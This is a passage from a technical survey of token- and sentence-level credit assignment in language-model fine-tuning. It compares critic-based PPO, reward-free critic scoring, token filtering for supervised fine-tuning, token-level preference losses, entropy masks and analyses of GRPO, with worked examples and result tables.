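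For $g$ attempts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(g)}$, let $\mathcal{I}^{-i}$ be all the attempts and rewards except those of attempt $i$. The critic's parameters $\phi$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{t}\big(V_\phi(s_t^{(i)}, \mathcal{I}^{-i}) - R(x, y^{(i)})\big)^2\Big]$$

For right-or-wrong rewards, Manvi and colleagues use cross-entropy in place of the squared error, which leads to the same ideal prediction.

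The extra information must not reveal which token the policy chose. It must be independent of the token $a_t$ given the prefix, $\mathcal{I} \perp a_t \mid s_t$, or the value is no longer a valid baseline. After "It lies in the", for example, "Australian" leads to a score of 0.8 and "state" to 0.2. A critic with the next token in its input would predict 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Subtracting that prediction from the score leaves zero in both cases, so neither token gets credit or blame even though the choice affected the score.

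If a critic is shown the attempt's own reward, its best prediction at every token is that reward, so every advantage is zero for any $\lambda$. When Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic, its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions on new problems had zero correlation with those of their main critic. The correlation was 0.70 for a critic given only the correct answer and 0.57 for one given no extra information.

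The policy writes each attempt independently, so other attempts satisfy the condition and don't change the true value of a prefix. They only make it easier to estimate. Venkatraman and colleagues had stated the same condition in August 2026. In their experiments, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the inputs and outputs of programs, an ordinary critic was a slightly worse baseline than the group mean, but a critic given three other attempts was better than both.

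Manvi and colleagues trained their critic on 32 attempts per problem by Qwen3-1.7B. They then tested it at nine points in each of 16 solutions, with eight continuations per point as the ground truth:

| Part of the solution | Error of ordinary critic | Error with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The text describes these as squared errors. If they are, the ordinary critic did worse in the middle third than always predicting 0.5, which would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The sample is small, but the critic's loss on two competition benchmarks also fell by about 10% with each doubling of the number of attempts.

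The researchers kept the critic fixed and trained the policy on only 1,024 new responses. All the PPO runs used critics trained on the same earlier data.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| PPO, other attempts, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6% | 57.4% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
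| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5% | 47.8% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| PPO, other attempts, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

With $\lambda = 0$, the ordinary critic was nearly useless, while the better critic gave the best results on every test, as expected from the trade-off between bias and noise. Because GRPO had no critic, it did not use the earlier data, so the comparison between the two critics is fairer than the comparison with GRPO.

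The better critic made little difference at $\lambda = 0.99$. Manvi and colleagues explain that a high $\lambda$ relies on the final reward instead of the critic. But at 0.99 the final reward barely affects the advantage estimates of tokens 1,000 positions earlier, and each estimate mostly sums changes in value over the next hundred tokens or so. In long solutions, the better critic may instead have made little difference because a mistake also lowers the advantage of the correct tokens just before it. The experiment tested one small model, only on mathematics, and didn't update the critic as the policy changed.

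### A critic in place of labels

A critic that can predict success might also replace the answer checker. Li, Li and colleagues call this Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) in *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with ordinary PPO, froze the critic, and continued training the policy with the critic's score as the only reward.

The raw score failed as a reward because the critic was biased against long responses. It gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and the outcome were the same (correlation −0.43). Long responses are more often wrong, but that only partly justifies their lower scores. In an early run that used the raw score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

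RFPO corrects the score $v$ for the response's length $\ell$ and turns it into a pass or a fail:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues fitted the correction $b$ and the threshold $\tau$ on 512 labelled responses. They measured the effect of length separately among right and wrong responses so that the correction wouldn't hide that long responses are more often wrong. The resulting rule agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of the sample. Using the corrected score without the threshold raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, but accuracy then fell to 16.2% as the responses grew longer. With a threshold, the policy gains nothing by raising a score that already passes.

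After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, and PPO with labels averaged 41.8%. The starting policy already averaged 40.0%, so the experiment could show little difference between the two methods. RFPO needed about 563,000 labelled responses beforehand to train the critic. That preparation took about 940 GPU-hours and also produced the starting policy. Each 300-step run then saved about 107 GPU-hours.

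A critic can also score responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the training responses were unfinished, and RFPO averaged 47.6% on two benchmarks during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO with labels. A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short, with fewer than 1% of responses finishing at the start of training and accuracy falling from 49.1% to 39.1%.

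Li and colleagues measured how early RFPO's critic can distinguish right responses from wrong ones, though RFPO doesn't test changes in value as credit because it uses $\lambda = 1$. The table shows how often the critic scored the right response in a pair higher than the wrong one, where chance is 50%.

| Tokens shown to the critic | Any two responses | Two attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|
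| 256 | 95.8% | 52.6% |
| 1,024 | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 96.7% | 64.7% |
| 4,096 | 97.6% | 83.6% |

Early in a response, the critic mainly predicts how hard the problem is. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because two attempts at the same problem may have nearly the same chance of success after 256 tokens. But subtracting one value from another in the same response cancels out the difficulty, so a critic can predict final results very well and still assign credit poorly. This may be why PPO's critic in the VinePPO study explained most of the variation but could hardly rank the next steps.

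### When a change in value reflects merit

If the values are exact and the policy writes all the text, the change in value at a token is its advantage, and it measures a real effect. Wang and colleagues derive a formula that treats the token as evidence:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

The same rule holds for a sentence. In the four-sentence example, the mistaken sentence lowers the odds of success from 1:1 to 1:9, so it is nine times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. Forcing the policy to write that sentence would lower its chance of success by the same amount, because its later choices depend only on the text so far.

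A step can raise the chance of success by luck. If the policy guesses at random on a question with four options, a correct guess raises that chance from 0.25 to 1 and gets a credit of +0.75, as much as a sound deduction with the same effect.

Tool results are another source of luck. Suppose a policy always writes the same web search query at a given point in its response, when its chance of success is 0.7. Two times in three, the search returns a good page and the chance rises to 0.9. Otherwise it falls to 0.3. The query has zero advantage because the policy always writes it, but the value (the chance of success) changes by +0.2 or −0.4. This change equals the query's advantage only when averaged over many searches.

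A learned critic can also assign an earlier mistake to a later token. Suppose the policy writes "12 boxes of 4 eggs make 46 eggs. Half of them break, so 23 are left." If the critic doesn't detect the multiplication error, its prediction may fall only at "23". Training with $\lambda = 0$ would then penalise the halving, which is correct, instead of the multiplication.

Even exact values describe only the current policy. A valid method gets negative credit if this policy often fails to carry it out, as with the two ways of solving an equation in the Phi-4 study. The correction in the four-sentence example gets +0.5 partly because it is rare. It raises the value from 0.1 to 0.6, so if every attempt without it fails, the policy must write it one time in six (0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1). If the policy always wrote it, the value before the correction would also be 0.6, and the correction would get no credit.

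A frozen critic becomes outdated as the policy improves. In RFPO, the critic's ranking accuracy stayed about the same for 310 steps, but its threshold for passing a response became too lenient. Its pass rate was initially 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the answer checker's, and by step 300 the gap was about 5 points.

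## How credit for parts enters fine-tuning

Developers can use credit scores in training as rewards, as multipliers on a response's advantage, as weights in supervised fine-tuning, or in a loss that compares the tokens of two responses.

When credit serves as a reward, each token's weight is the sum of the credits from that point onward, minus a baseline:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} c_k - b(s_t)\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

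In the earlier example of prefix scores, the false Canberra sentence has a credit of −0.7. The sentence after it adds 0.1, so the false sentence gets a weight of −0.6 before any baseline is subtracted. Text2Grad gives its token rewards to PPO in this way.

A multiplier keeps the advantage $A$ of the whole response and changes how much of it each token receives:

$$\sum_t w_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

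If each word is one token, the Canberra response has 25 tokens. Suppose "state", "of" and "Victoria" each get a weight of 4.67 and the other 22 words each get 0.5, so that the average is 1. With an advantage of −0.5, the three wrong words receive −2.33 each and every other word receives −0.25. The true sentences still get a small penalty, because a positive multiplier can't change the advantage's sign. RTT avoids this limit by adding token values to the response's advantage instead of multiplying.

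Supervised fine-tuning has no advantage to multiply, so the weight $m_t$ goes directly on the imitation loss:

$$-\frac{\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_t m_t}$$

A mask sets every $m_t$ to 0 or 1. Masking "state of Victoria" trains the model to imitate the other 22 words without pushing it towards or away from the false location. But the masked words stay in the prefix, so the model still learns to write the last sentence after a false one.

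A token-level preference loss compares the preferred response $y^c$ with the rejected response $y^r$ position by position. Let $u_t = \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)]$ be a token's score as in DPO. A simple version is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\big(u^c_t - u^r_t\big)$$

If the preferred response has "Australian Capital Territory" instead of "state of Victoria", the terms for the earlier positions cancel, as they do in DPO. Training then raises the probability of "Australian" relative to "state", "Capital" relative to "of", and "Territory" relative to "Victoria".

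### Dropping tokens from supervised fine-tuning

Even a good example contains many tokens that teach the model nothing new about the task. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) looks for these tokens by comparing the base model with a reference model, a copy fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. A token's score is its loss under the base model minus its loss under the reference model. The score is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if fine-tuning raised the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0 if the probability stayed at 0.99. The method keeps the highest-scoring 60% of tokens across the whole dataset, so a poor example can lose all its tokens.

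The score relies on the reference model being better than the base model, and it doesn't test whether a token is true. If the 10,000 examples often placed Canberra in Victoria, "Victoria" would get a high score.

In a second version, the reference model changes during training. Pang and colleagues split 50,000 examples into five parts, used the current reference model to clean the next part, and trained that model on the tokens that remained. The last reference model is the final model. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

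| Base model | All tokens | Random 60% | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

The paper reports a 6.3% relative improvement for the smallest model, or 3.1 points. Removing tokens at random didn't help, so the gain comes from the choice of tokens. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages, account for two thirds of the 3B model's gain and all of the 8B model's. Both models' scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell slightly.

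Cleaning the data with a stronger reference model doesn't necessarily produce a better fine-tuned model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 68.2 on MMLU, compared with 56.9 for the usual reference model, but using it to clean the data for the 3B model left that model's MMLU score unchanged at about 57.

Pang and colleagues also derive a condition for when cleaning should help. They treat an uninformative token as a wrongly labelled one, so dropping tokens reduces the share of wrong labels, $\eta$, but leaves less data. Their upper bound on the error improves if

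$$\eta_{\text{all}} - \eta_{\text{kept}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{M}}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 1\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens, $r$ the share kept, and $\delta$ sets the level of confidence. For 10 million tokens, $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is 0.0003, so almost any reduction in wrong labels would be enough. But a better upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the derivation assumes independent tokens, which the tokens of a sentence are not.

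XTF avoids the cost of training a reference model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, compute three scores from the base model and drop a token if any one of them is too low:

- Reasoning importance is the token's attention score. XTF drops unusually low values.
- Knowledge novelty is 1 minus the probability that the base model gives the token. XTF drops tokens with a probability above 95%, such as "216" in "220 − 4 = 216".
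- Task relevance measures how close the token's embedding is to the average for the task. XTF sorts these scores into clusters and drops the second lowest, since the lowest consists mostly of symbols for spaces.

The novelty filter removes at most about 13% of the tokens in GSM8K for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This limit is 2% divided by 15%, because the paper reports that moving the threshold by one percentage point affects about 2% of all tokens, or more than 15% of those the filter removes.

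Across ten combinations of model and training method, average accuracy on GSM8K was 37.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.7% with XTF. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, it rose from 30.4% to 37.1%. An adapted version of Token Cleaning reached 41.0% on GSM8K and 33.7% on PubMedQA. Dropping the 5% of whole examples that the model found hardest to predict gave 41.4% on GSM8K and 31.4% on PubMedQA, so this simpler filter did as well as Token Cleaning on GSM8K.

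The results depend heavily on the thresholds. Yang and colleagues tried 27 combinations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, varying the share each filter removes by up to three percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 56.2% with no clear pattern, which suggests a lot of noise between runs. Their chosen setting was the best of the 27. The average of 49.8% is probably a fairer estimate and is still well above the 42.9% from ordinary fine-tuning.

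Of the three filters, the novelty filter helped most when used alone, which is puzzling because the tokens it drops barely affect training. The imitation loss pushes a token's raw score up by $1 - p$, where $p$ is its probability, so a token at 95% gets a twentieth of the largest possible push. One explanation is that training software usually averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so dropping easy tokens amounts to taking larger steps on the others.

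Critical-token fine-tuning keeps far fewer tokens. Ruan and colleagues had each model solve GSM8K problems and set $m_t = 1$ only for the critical tokens in its correct solutions. A token was critical if both tested replacements led to a wrong answer. These were often less than 12% of the total. The loss leaves out the other tokens, so the model is free to vary its wording there. The table shows average accuracy on eleven mathematics benchmarks. The entropy and attention columns show results when the same share of tokens is selected by those measures.

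| Model | All tokens | High entropy | High attention | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 39.7% | 39.3% | 38.6% | 42.3% |

Substitution thus selected better tokens than either signal that takes less compute. The gain for Llama is fragile because it comes from a single benchmark of questions about tables. The average over the other ten benchmarks fell slightly. The models trained on critical tokens also retained more variety in their outputs. When Ruan and colleagues continued training with GRPO, these models did better than those trained on all tokens.

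They test each replacement with a single greedy continuation, so the replay noise that Matteson measured can change the mask.

### Comparing tokens after two responses diverge

DPO assumes that people compare whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, assume instead that there is a preference at every position. Their method, TBPO, applies the reward model's preference formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to single tokens:

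$$P(y^c_t \text{ preferred to } y^r_t) = \sigma\big(S(s^c_t, y^c_t) - S(s^r_t, y^r_t)\big)$$

In one version, TBPO-Q, $S$ is the expected reward if the starting model continues after that token. In the other, TBPO-A, $S$ is the token's advantage.

Comparing the two tokens' expected rewards becomes misleading once their prefixes differ. "Australian" and "state" both follow "It lies in the", so comparing them is fair. The next comparison is between "Capital" after "Australian" and "of" after "state". In the earlier example, the prefix ending in "Australian" leads to a score of 0.8 and the one ending in "state" to 0.2, whatever comes next. The expected rewards of "Capital" and "of" therefore differ by 0.6, though neither token affected the score.

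The simple loss would still try to explain the 0.6 by changing the probabilities of these two tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would have to change the ratio between them by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. TBPO-Q adds a term for the prefixes:

$$u^c_t - u^r_t + \beta\big[\log Z(s^c_t) - \log Z(s^r_t)\big]$$

Here $\beta \log Z(s)$ is a kind of value for prefix $s$. In the example it is 0.8 for one prefix and 0.2 for the other. This term accounts for the whole difference, so the probabilities of "Capital" and "of" can stay as they are. A small network attached to the language model learns to predict $\log Z$. TBPO-A has a similar term and estimates it from how far the policy has moved from the starting model at each prefix.

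The table shows average scores for Llama 3 8B on six tests of general ability, with a standard error of about 0.4. BPO uses the same family of losses as TBPO but compares whole responses. TDPO is an earlier variant of DPO that limits drift at each token.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 66.2 |
| BPO | 65.7 |
| TDPO | 67.9 |
| TBPO without the prefix term | 68.4 |
| TBPO-Q | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 70.5 |

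Moving from whole responses to tokens added 2.7 points, and correcting for different prefixes added another 2. Two AI judges compared the models' answers to 200 dialogue prompts with the answers in the dataset, and preferred TBPO's answers 95% to 98% of the time and DPO's 86% to 88%. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs, TBPO's average score fell by nearly 3 points.

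The method still has no information about which token the annotator preferred, so it counts every position as a win for the preferred response. Its proof that training finds the best token-level policy depends on this model of preferences being right. But the model multiplies the win probabilities at each position to get the probability that one response beats the other, and the results for the two responses can sum to less than 100%. With two positions at even odds, each response has a 25% chance of winning, which leaves 50% unassigned.

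TBPO also pairs tokens by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. An extra word near the start therefore misaligns every later pair. If the preferred response is better because it adds a final sentence with Canberra's population, that sentence may lie beyond the cut-off and receive no training signal. Pivotal token pairs avoid both problems because the two tokens share a prefix and nothing follows them.

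### Training only on uncertain tokens

In reinforcement learning, the simplest multiplier is a mask. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, update only the 20% of tokens at which the policy's entropy is highest:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H_t \text{ is in the top 20\%} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Among more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

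They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Compared with updating every token, the mask made the following difference:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | About the same | About the same |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Keeping 10% or 50% of the tokens also did worse than keeping 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask preserves exploration and larger models benefit more from it.

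The result for the 8B model is easy to explain. If the policy was almost certain to write a token, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, so masking it changes little. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved. One possible reason is that the policy occasionally writes a very improbable token where it is otherwise confident. Such a token has a large gradient, which the mask removes.

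The mask can also remove the token that matters most. In the Canberra example, the policy writes "Australian" five times in six and "state" once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.45. An even choice between "fine", "lovely" and "pleasant" has an entropy of 1.10. With a threshold of 0.672, training would update on the harmless adjective and skip the choice that caused the error, along with any other mistake the policy makes with confidence.

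Ruan and colleagues partly test the same idea by training only on high-entropy tokens in supervised fine-tuning. This beat training on all tokens for two of their five models and did slightly worse for the other three. These results don't contradict those from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different tokens and learns from the outcomes, while Ruan and colleagues' models imitate a single solution that they already produce.

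### From a sentence's credit to its tokens

A sentence's credit must still be assigned to its tokens. A developer can place it all on the last token, spread it evenly or divide it among the tokens according to some measure of importance. The effect also depends on whether the tokens' credits are used as rewards, which count towards all earlier tokens, or directly as weights. The table shows what three words of "It lies in the state of Victoria" receive from the sentence's credit of −0.7, before any baseline is subtracted.

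| Rule | "It" | "state" | "Victoria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of −0.7 at the last token | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Reward of −0.1 at each of the seven tokens | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Reward of −0.7 at "state" | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Direct weight of −0.7 on each token | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Direct weight of −4.9 on "state" alone | 0 | −4.9 | 0 |

Spreading a reward evenly still penalizes the opening word seven times as much as "Victoria", because most of the reward falls before the policy reaches the place name. Attention-based credit has the same problem. With all three kinds of reward, the two true sentences before the one containing "Victoria" also receive the full −0.7, but using direct weights avoids penalizing them.

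### Token weights and sentence length

Dividing a sentence's credit among its tokens can change the total by accident. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that act in text environments, where the unit is an action such as "go to shelf". Their method, FACTOR, first fixes the total credit for each action and then divides it among the action's tokens.

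Length is one source of error because many training programs average the loss over all tokens in a batch, so a longer unit contributes more terms. In the paper's example, a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6, more than the 3.0 from a three-token action with a credit of 1.0.

The other source is token weights that don't average 1. In SERL, an earlier method, the average weight within an action differed from 1 by a median of 6.7%, and by more than 10% in 28% of actions.

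Both errors appear in a response with a false sentence of 5 tokens, given a credit of −1, and a true sentence of 50 tokens, given a credit of +1. If a method raises the weight of one important token in each sentence from 1 to 3, the average weight becomes 1.4 in the short sentence and 1.04 in the long one.

| Rule | False sentence, 5 tokens | True sentence, 50 tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, equal weights | −0.09 | +0.91 | +0.82 |
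| Average over all tokens, important tokens tripled | −0.13 | +0.95 | +0.82 |
| Average within each sentence first, important tokens tripled | −0.70 | +0.52 | −0.18 |
| The same, with weights rescaled to average 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |

Averaging over all tokens gives the long sentence ten times the influence of the short one. Averaging within sentences removes that difference, but the tripled weight then strengthens the short sentence by 40% and the long one by only 4%. Rescaling the weights restores the intended balance.

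FACTOR does both. For an action with $L$ tokens, the weight of token $j$ is

$$\omega_j = 1 - \eta + \eta\, L\, \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_j/\tau)$$

The weights average 1 for any scores $s_j$, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the weights can depart from equal shares. FACTOR computes the scores by giving a copy of the model the environment's reply to the action and measuring how much this changes the probability of each token.

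The policy gradient doesn't require averaging over the tokens in a unit. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if the sentence counts as one choice, its credit should multiply the sum of its token gradients, whether there are 50 or 5. If two sentences of those lengths have equal credit, averaging within sentences gives each token in the longer one a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one.

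In practice, averaging within actions worked better. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three simulated environments, with three runs of each method:

| Method | Household tasks | Online shopping | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, average over all tokens | 88.5% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| SERL, average within actions | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR, average over all tokens | 90.3% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
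| FACTOR, average within actions | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |

Without the rescaling, FACTOR's success rate was about the same on household tasks, 1.3 points lower in shopping and 1.9 points lower in science. Giving every action the same credit lowered the success rate more, by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Weighting the tokens within each action equally made no real difference on household tasks but reduced success by 1.6 and 2.1 points in the other two environments. Shuffling the weights among an action's tokens did worse than equal weights in all three environments, though by only 0.1 points in shopping.

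Ma and colleagues point out that their method preserves the average weight but not the size or direction of the gradient. If all the weight in "It lies in the state of Victoria" fell on "of", which the policy is almost certain to write after "state", the weights would still average 1, but the update would barely change the policy.

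## Whether whole-response rewards already credit the right tokens

The case for finer credit usually rests on four premises:

1. A single reward for the whole response teaches all its tokens alike.
2. Only some of those tokens matter to the result.
3. Developers can find the tokens that matter.
4. Training that uses them improves a model more than ordinary training at the same cost.

If the first premise is false, ordinary training may already provide much of the benefit expected from finer credit assignment. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states a version of the premise as a theorem. It says that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can separate good responses from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within a response. The theorem is right about the weights, but the model's parameters change by the sum of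 the weighted gradients from many responses, and that sum can affect two tokens very differently even if they had the same weight in one response.

### An update that is right only on average

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that a shared reward gives the same average update as exact token rewards would. They call this the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. It assumes that each token has a true but unknown reward $r_k$ and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards, $R = \sum_k r_k$. (The theorem also allows a discounted sum.)

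The proof works like the argument for RED. The rewards before token $t$ depend only on the prefix, so adding them to the rewards from that token onward has no effect on the average update. Together the earlier and later rewards make up $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

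Training with whole-response rewards doesn't require knowing the reward for each token. The average update is the same whether the token rewards fall on the last token or are spread over the response, but it can't penalise a fault that doesn't affect the score.

He and colleagues define "token-level modeling" as having an unbiased update, and by that definition REINFORCE and GRPO both have it. (GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation alter the average update somewhat.) But an unbiased update can be very noisy. Suppose that half of the Canberra responses mention the city's artificial lake, which has no effect on the score. As before, five responses in six score 0.8, the rest score 0.2, and the baseline is 0.7. The words about the lake should get zero credit, but in any one response they get +0.1 or −0.5. Their average weight over four such responses has a standard error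 of 0.11, about as large as the true credit of "Australian" (+0.1). Over 400 responses, the standard error falls to 0.011.

The first premise is therefore false for the average update. This doesn't refute the weaker claim that, with a realistic number of responses, there is too much noise to tell which tokens deserve the credit.

The paper supports this weaker claim. It acknowledges "an apparent margin of error" in using one response's score, and it derives a better weight, the token's advantage. He and colleagues expect PPO to learn more efficiently than GRPO if its critic is good. They also propose TRePO, which estimates values by sampling continuations at selected positions, much as VinePPO does. On this account, a whole-response reward provides enough information, but better estimates of each token's share of the reward can still speed up learning.

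### Outcome rewards compared with step rewards

A related question is whether developers should pay people to score every step of a solution (process supervision) or only score the result (outcome supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare how much data each approach needs when the responses come from a fixed dataset. They fit a model of step rewards so that its sums match the recorded totals, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. With $n$ responses of $H$ steps each, the error in the estimated quality of a new policy $\pi$ is at most about

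$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

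This is surprising because errors on individual steps could cancel out. A fitted model might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate the next by 0.3, and the total would still be right. But if many routes lead through the same state, the model has to match the total for every combination of a route in and a route out, so large errors of this kind would make some of those totals wrong.

In text, only one sequence of steps leads to each prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when tokens are appended to the state, $C$ becomes the largest ratio for a whole response, which can grow exponentially with length. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, the response becomes about 13,800 times as probable. The bound's data requirement also grows with $H^3$, so if every token counts as a step, going from 500 tokens to 23,000 multiplies it by about 97,000. This is an upper limit,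 and the amount of data actually needed may be much lower.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, the same authors (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) study policies that gather their own data, and again find near-equivalence under a similar coverage condition. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of $d$, the number of dimensions in the reward function, if the policy gets step rewards, and exponentially in $d$ if it gets only the total. This rules out a general equivalence, but they built the problems to be hard, so the result doesn't show that language tasks behave this way.

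Neither result settles the first premise. Process supervision adds new information from a judge, whereas most credit methods only estimate how an existing score depends on each part. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision comes from the limits of current algorithms, so an algorithm with better credit assignment could still help. They also prove that step rewards equal to any policy's advantages lead to the same best policy as the original reward, because the advantages add up to the improvement over that policy. But rewarding each step with the expected final reward after it can produce a policy that is worse than the best one by at least a third of the reward range.

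### How shared tokens cancel

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, computed each token's log-probability before and after a single GRPO update, on the same responses. For nearly half of the tokens, the change was opposite to the sign of their response's advantage. Almost the same share of tokens rose in correct responses as in incorrect ones. When the researchers trained only on the correct responses, the pattern largely disappeared, so it must come from the interaction between correct and incorrect responses.

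The explanation starts with a linear approximation. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, $A_j$ the advantage of its response, $\eta$ the step size and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch. Then

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

The first term is the push from the token's own advantage. The sum collects the pushes from all other tokens in the batch, each in proportion to how far its gradient points the same way. Cheng and colleagues estimate this overlap from the model's last layer. For two copies of the same token, with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$ and hidden states $h_j$ and $h_k$, it is roughly

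$$(h_j \cdot h_k)(1 - p_j)(1 - p_k)$$

The product of the last two factors is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. Copies of a token therefore influence each other mainly where the model was unsure. Different tokens usually have little overlap, except when both are real options after the same prefix, such as "Australian" and "state", because raising the probability of one has to lower the probability of the other.

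Suppose the policy answers the egg problem four times, twice correctly and twice with 46 instead of 48. GRPO gives the correct responses an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. In the simplest case, an update to one copy of a token applies fully to its other copies and doesn't affect different tokens. Each token then changes in proportion to the summed advantages of the responses that contain it.

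| Token | Right responses with it | Wrong responses with it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "48" | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| "46" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "Next" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "half" | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| "Clearly" | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The changes to the opening word cancel out, and the decisive numbers get the largest changes, even though the program had no labels showing which tokens mattered. "Next" becomes less probable even in the right response that contains it, and "half" becomes more probable even in the wrong one. These reversals require strong coupling between copies of the same token. If the overlap between two copies is a fraction $c$ of a token's overlap with itself, "Next" in the right response changes by $1 - 2c$, which is negative only when $c$ exceeds one half. In real batches a common token may have hundreds of copies, so weaker coupling can be enough.

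"Clearly" gets as much credit as "48" because it happened to occur only in the correct responses. The sum measures the association between a token and success, which Cheng and colleagues write as a covariance. Hidden credit is therefore a proxy in Zhang's tiers of evidence.

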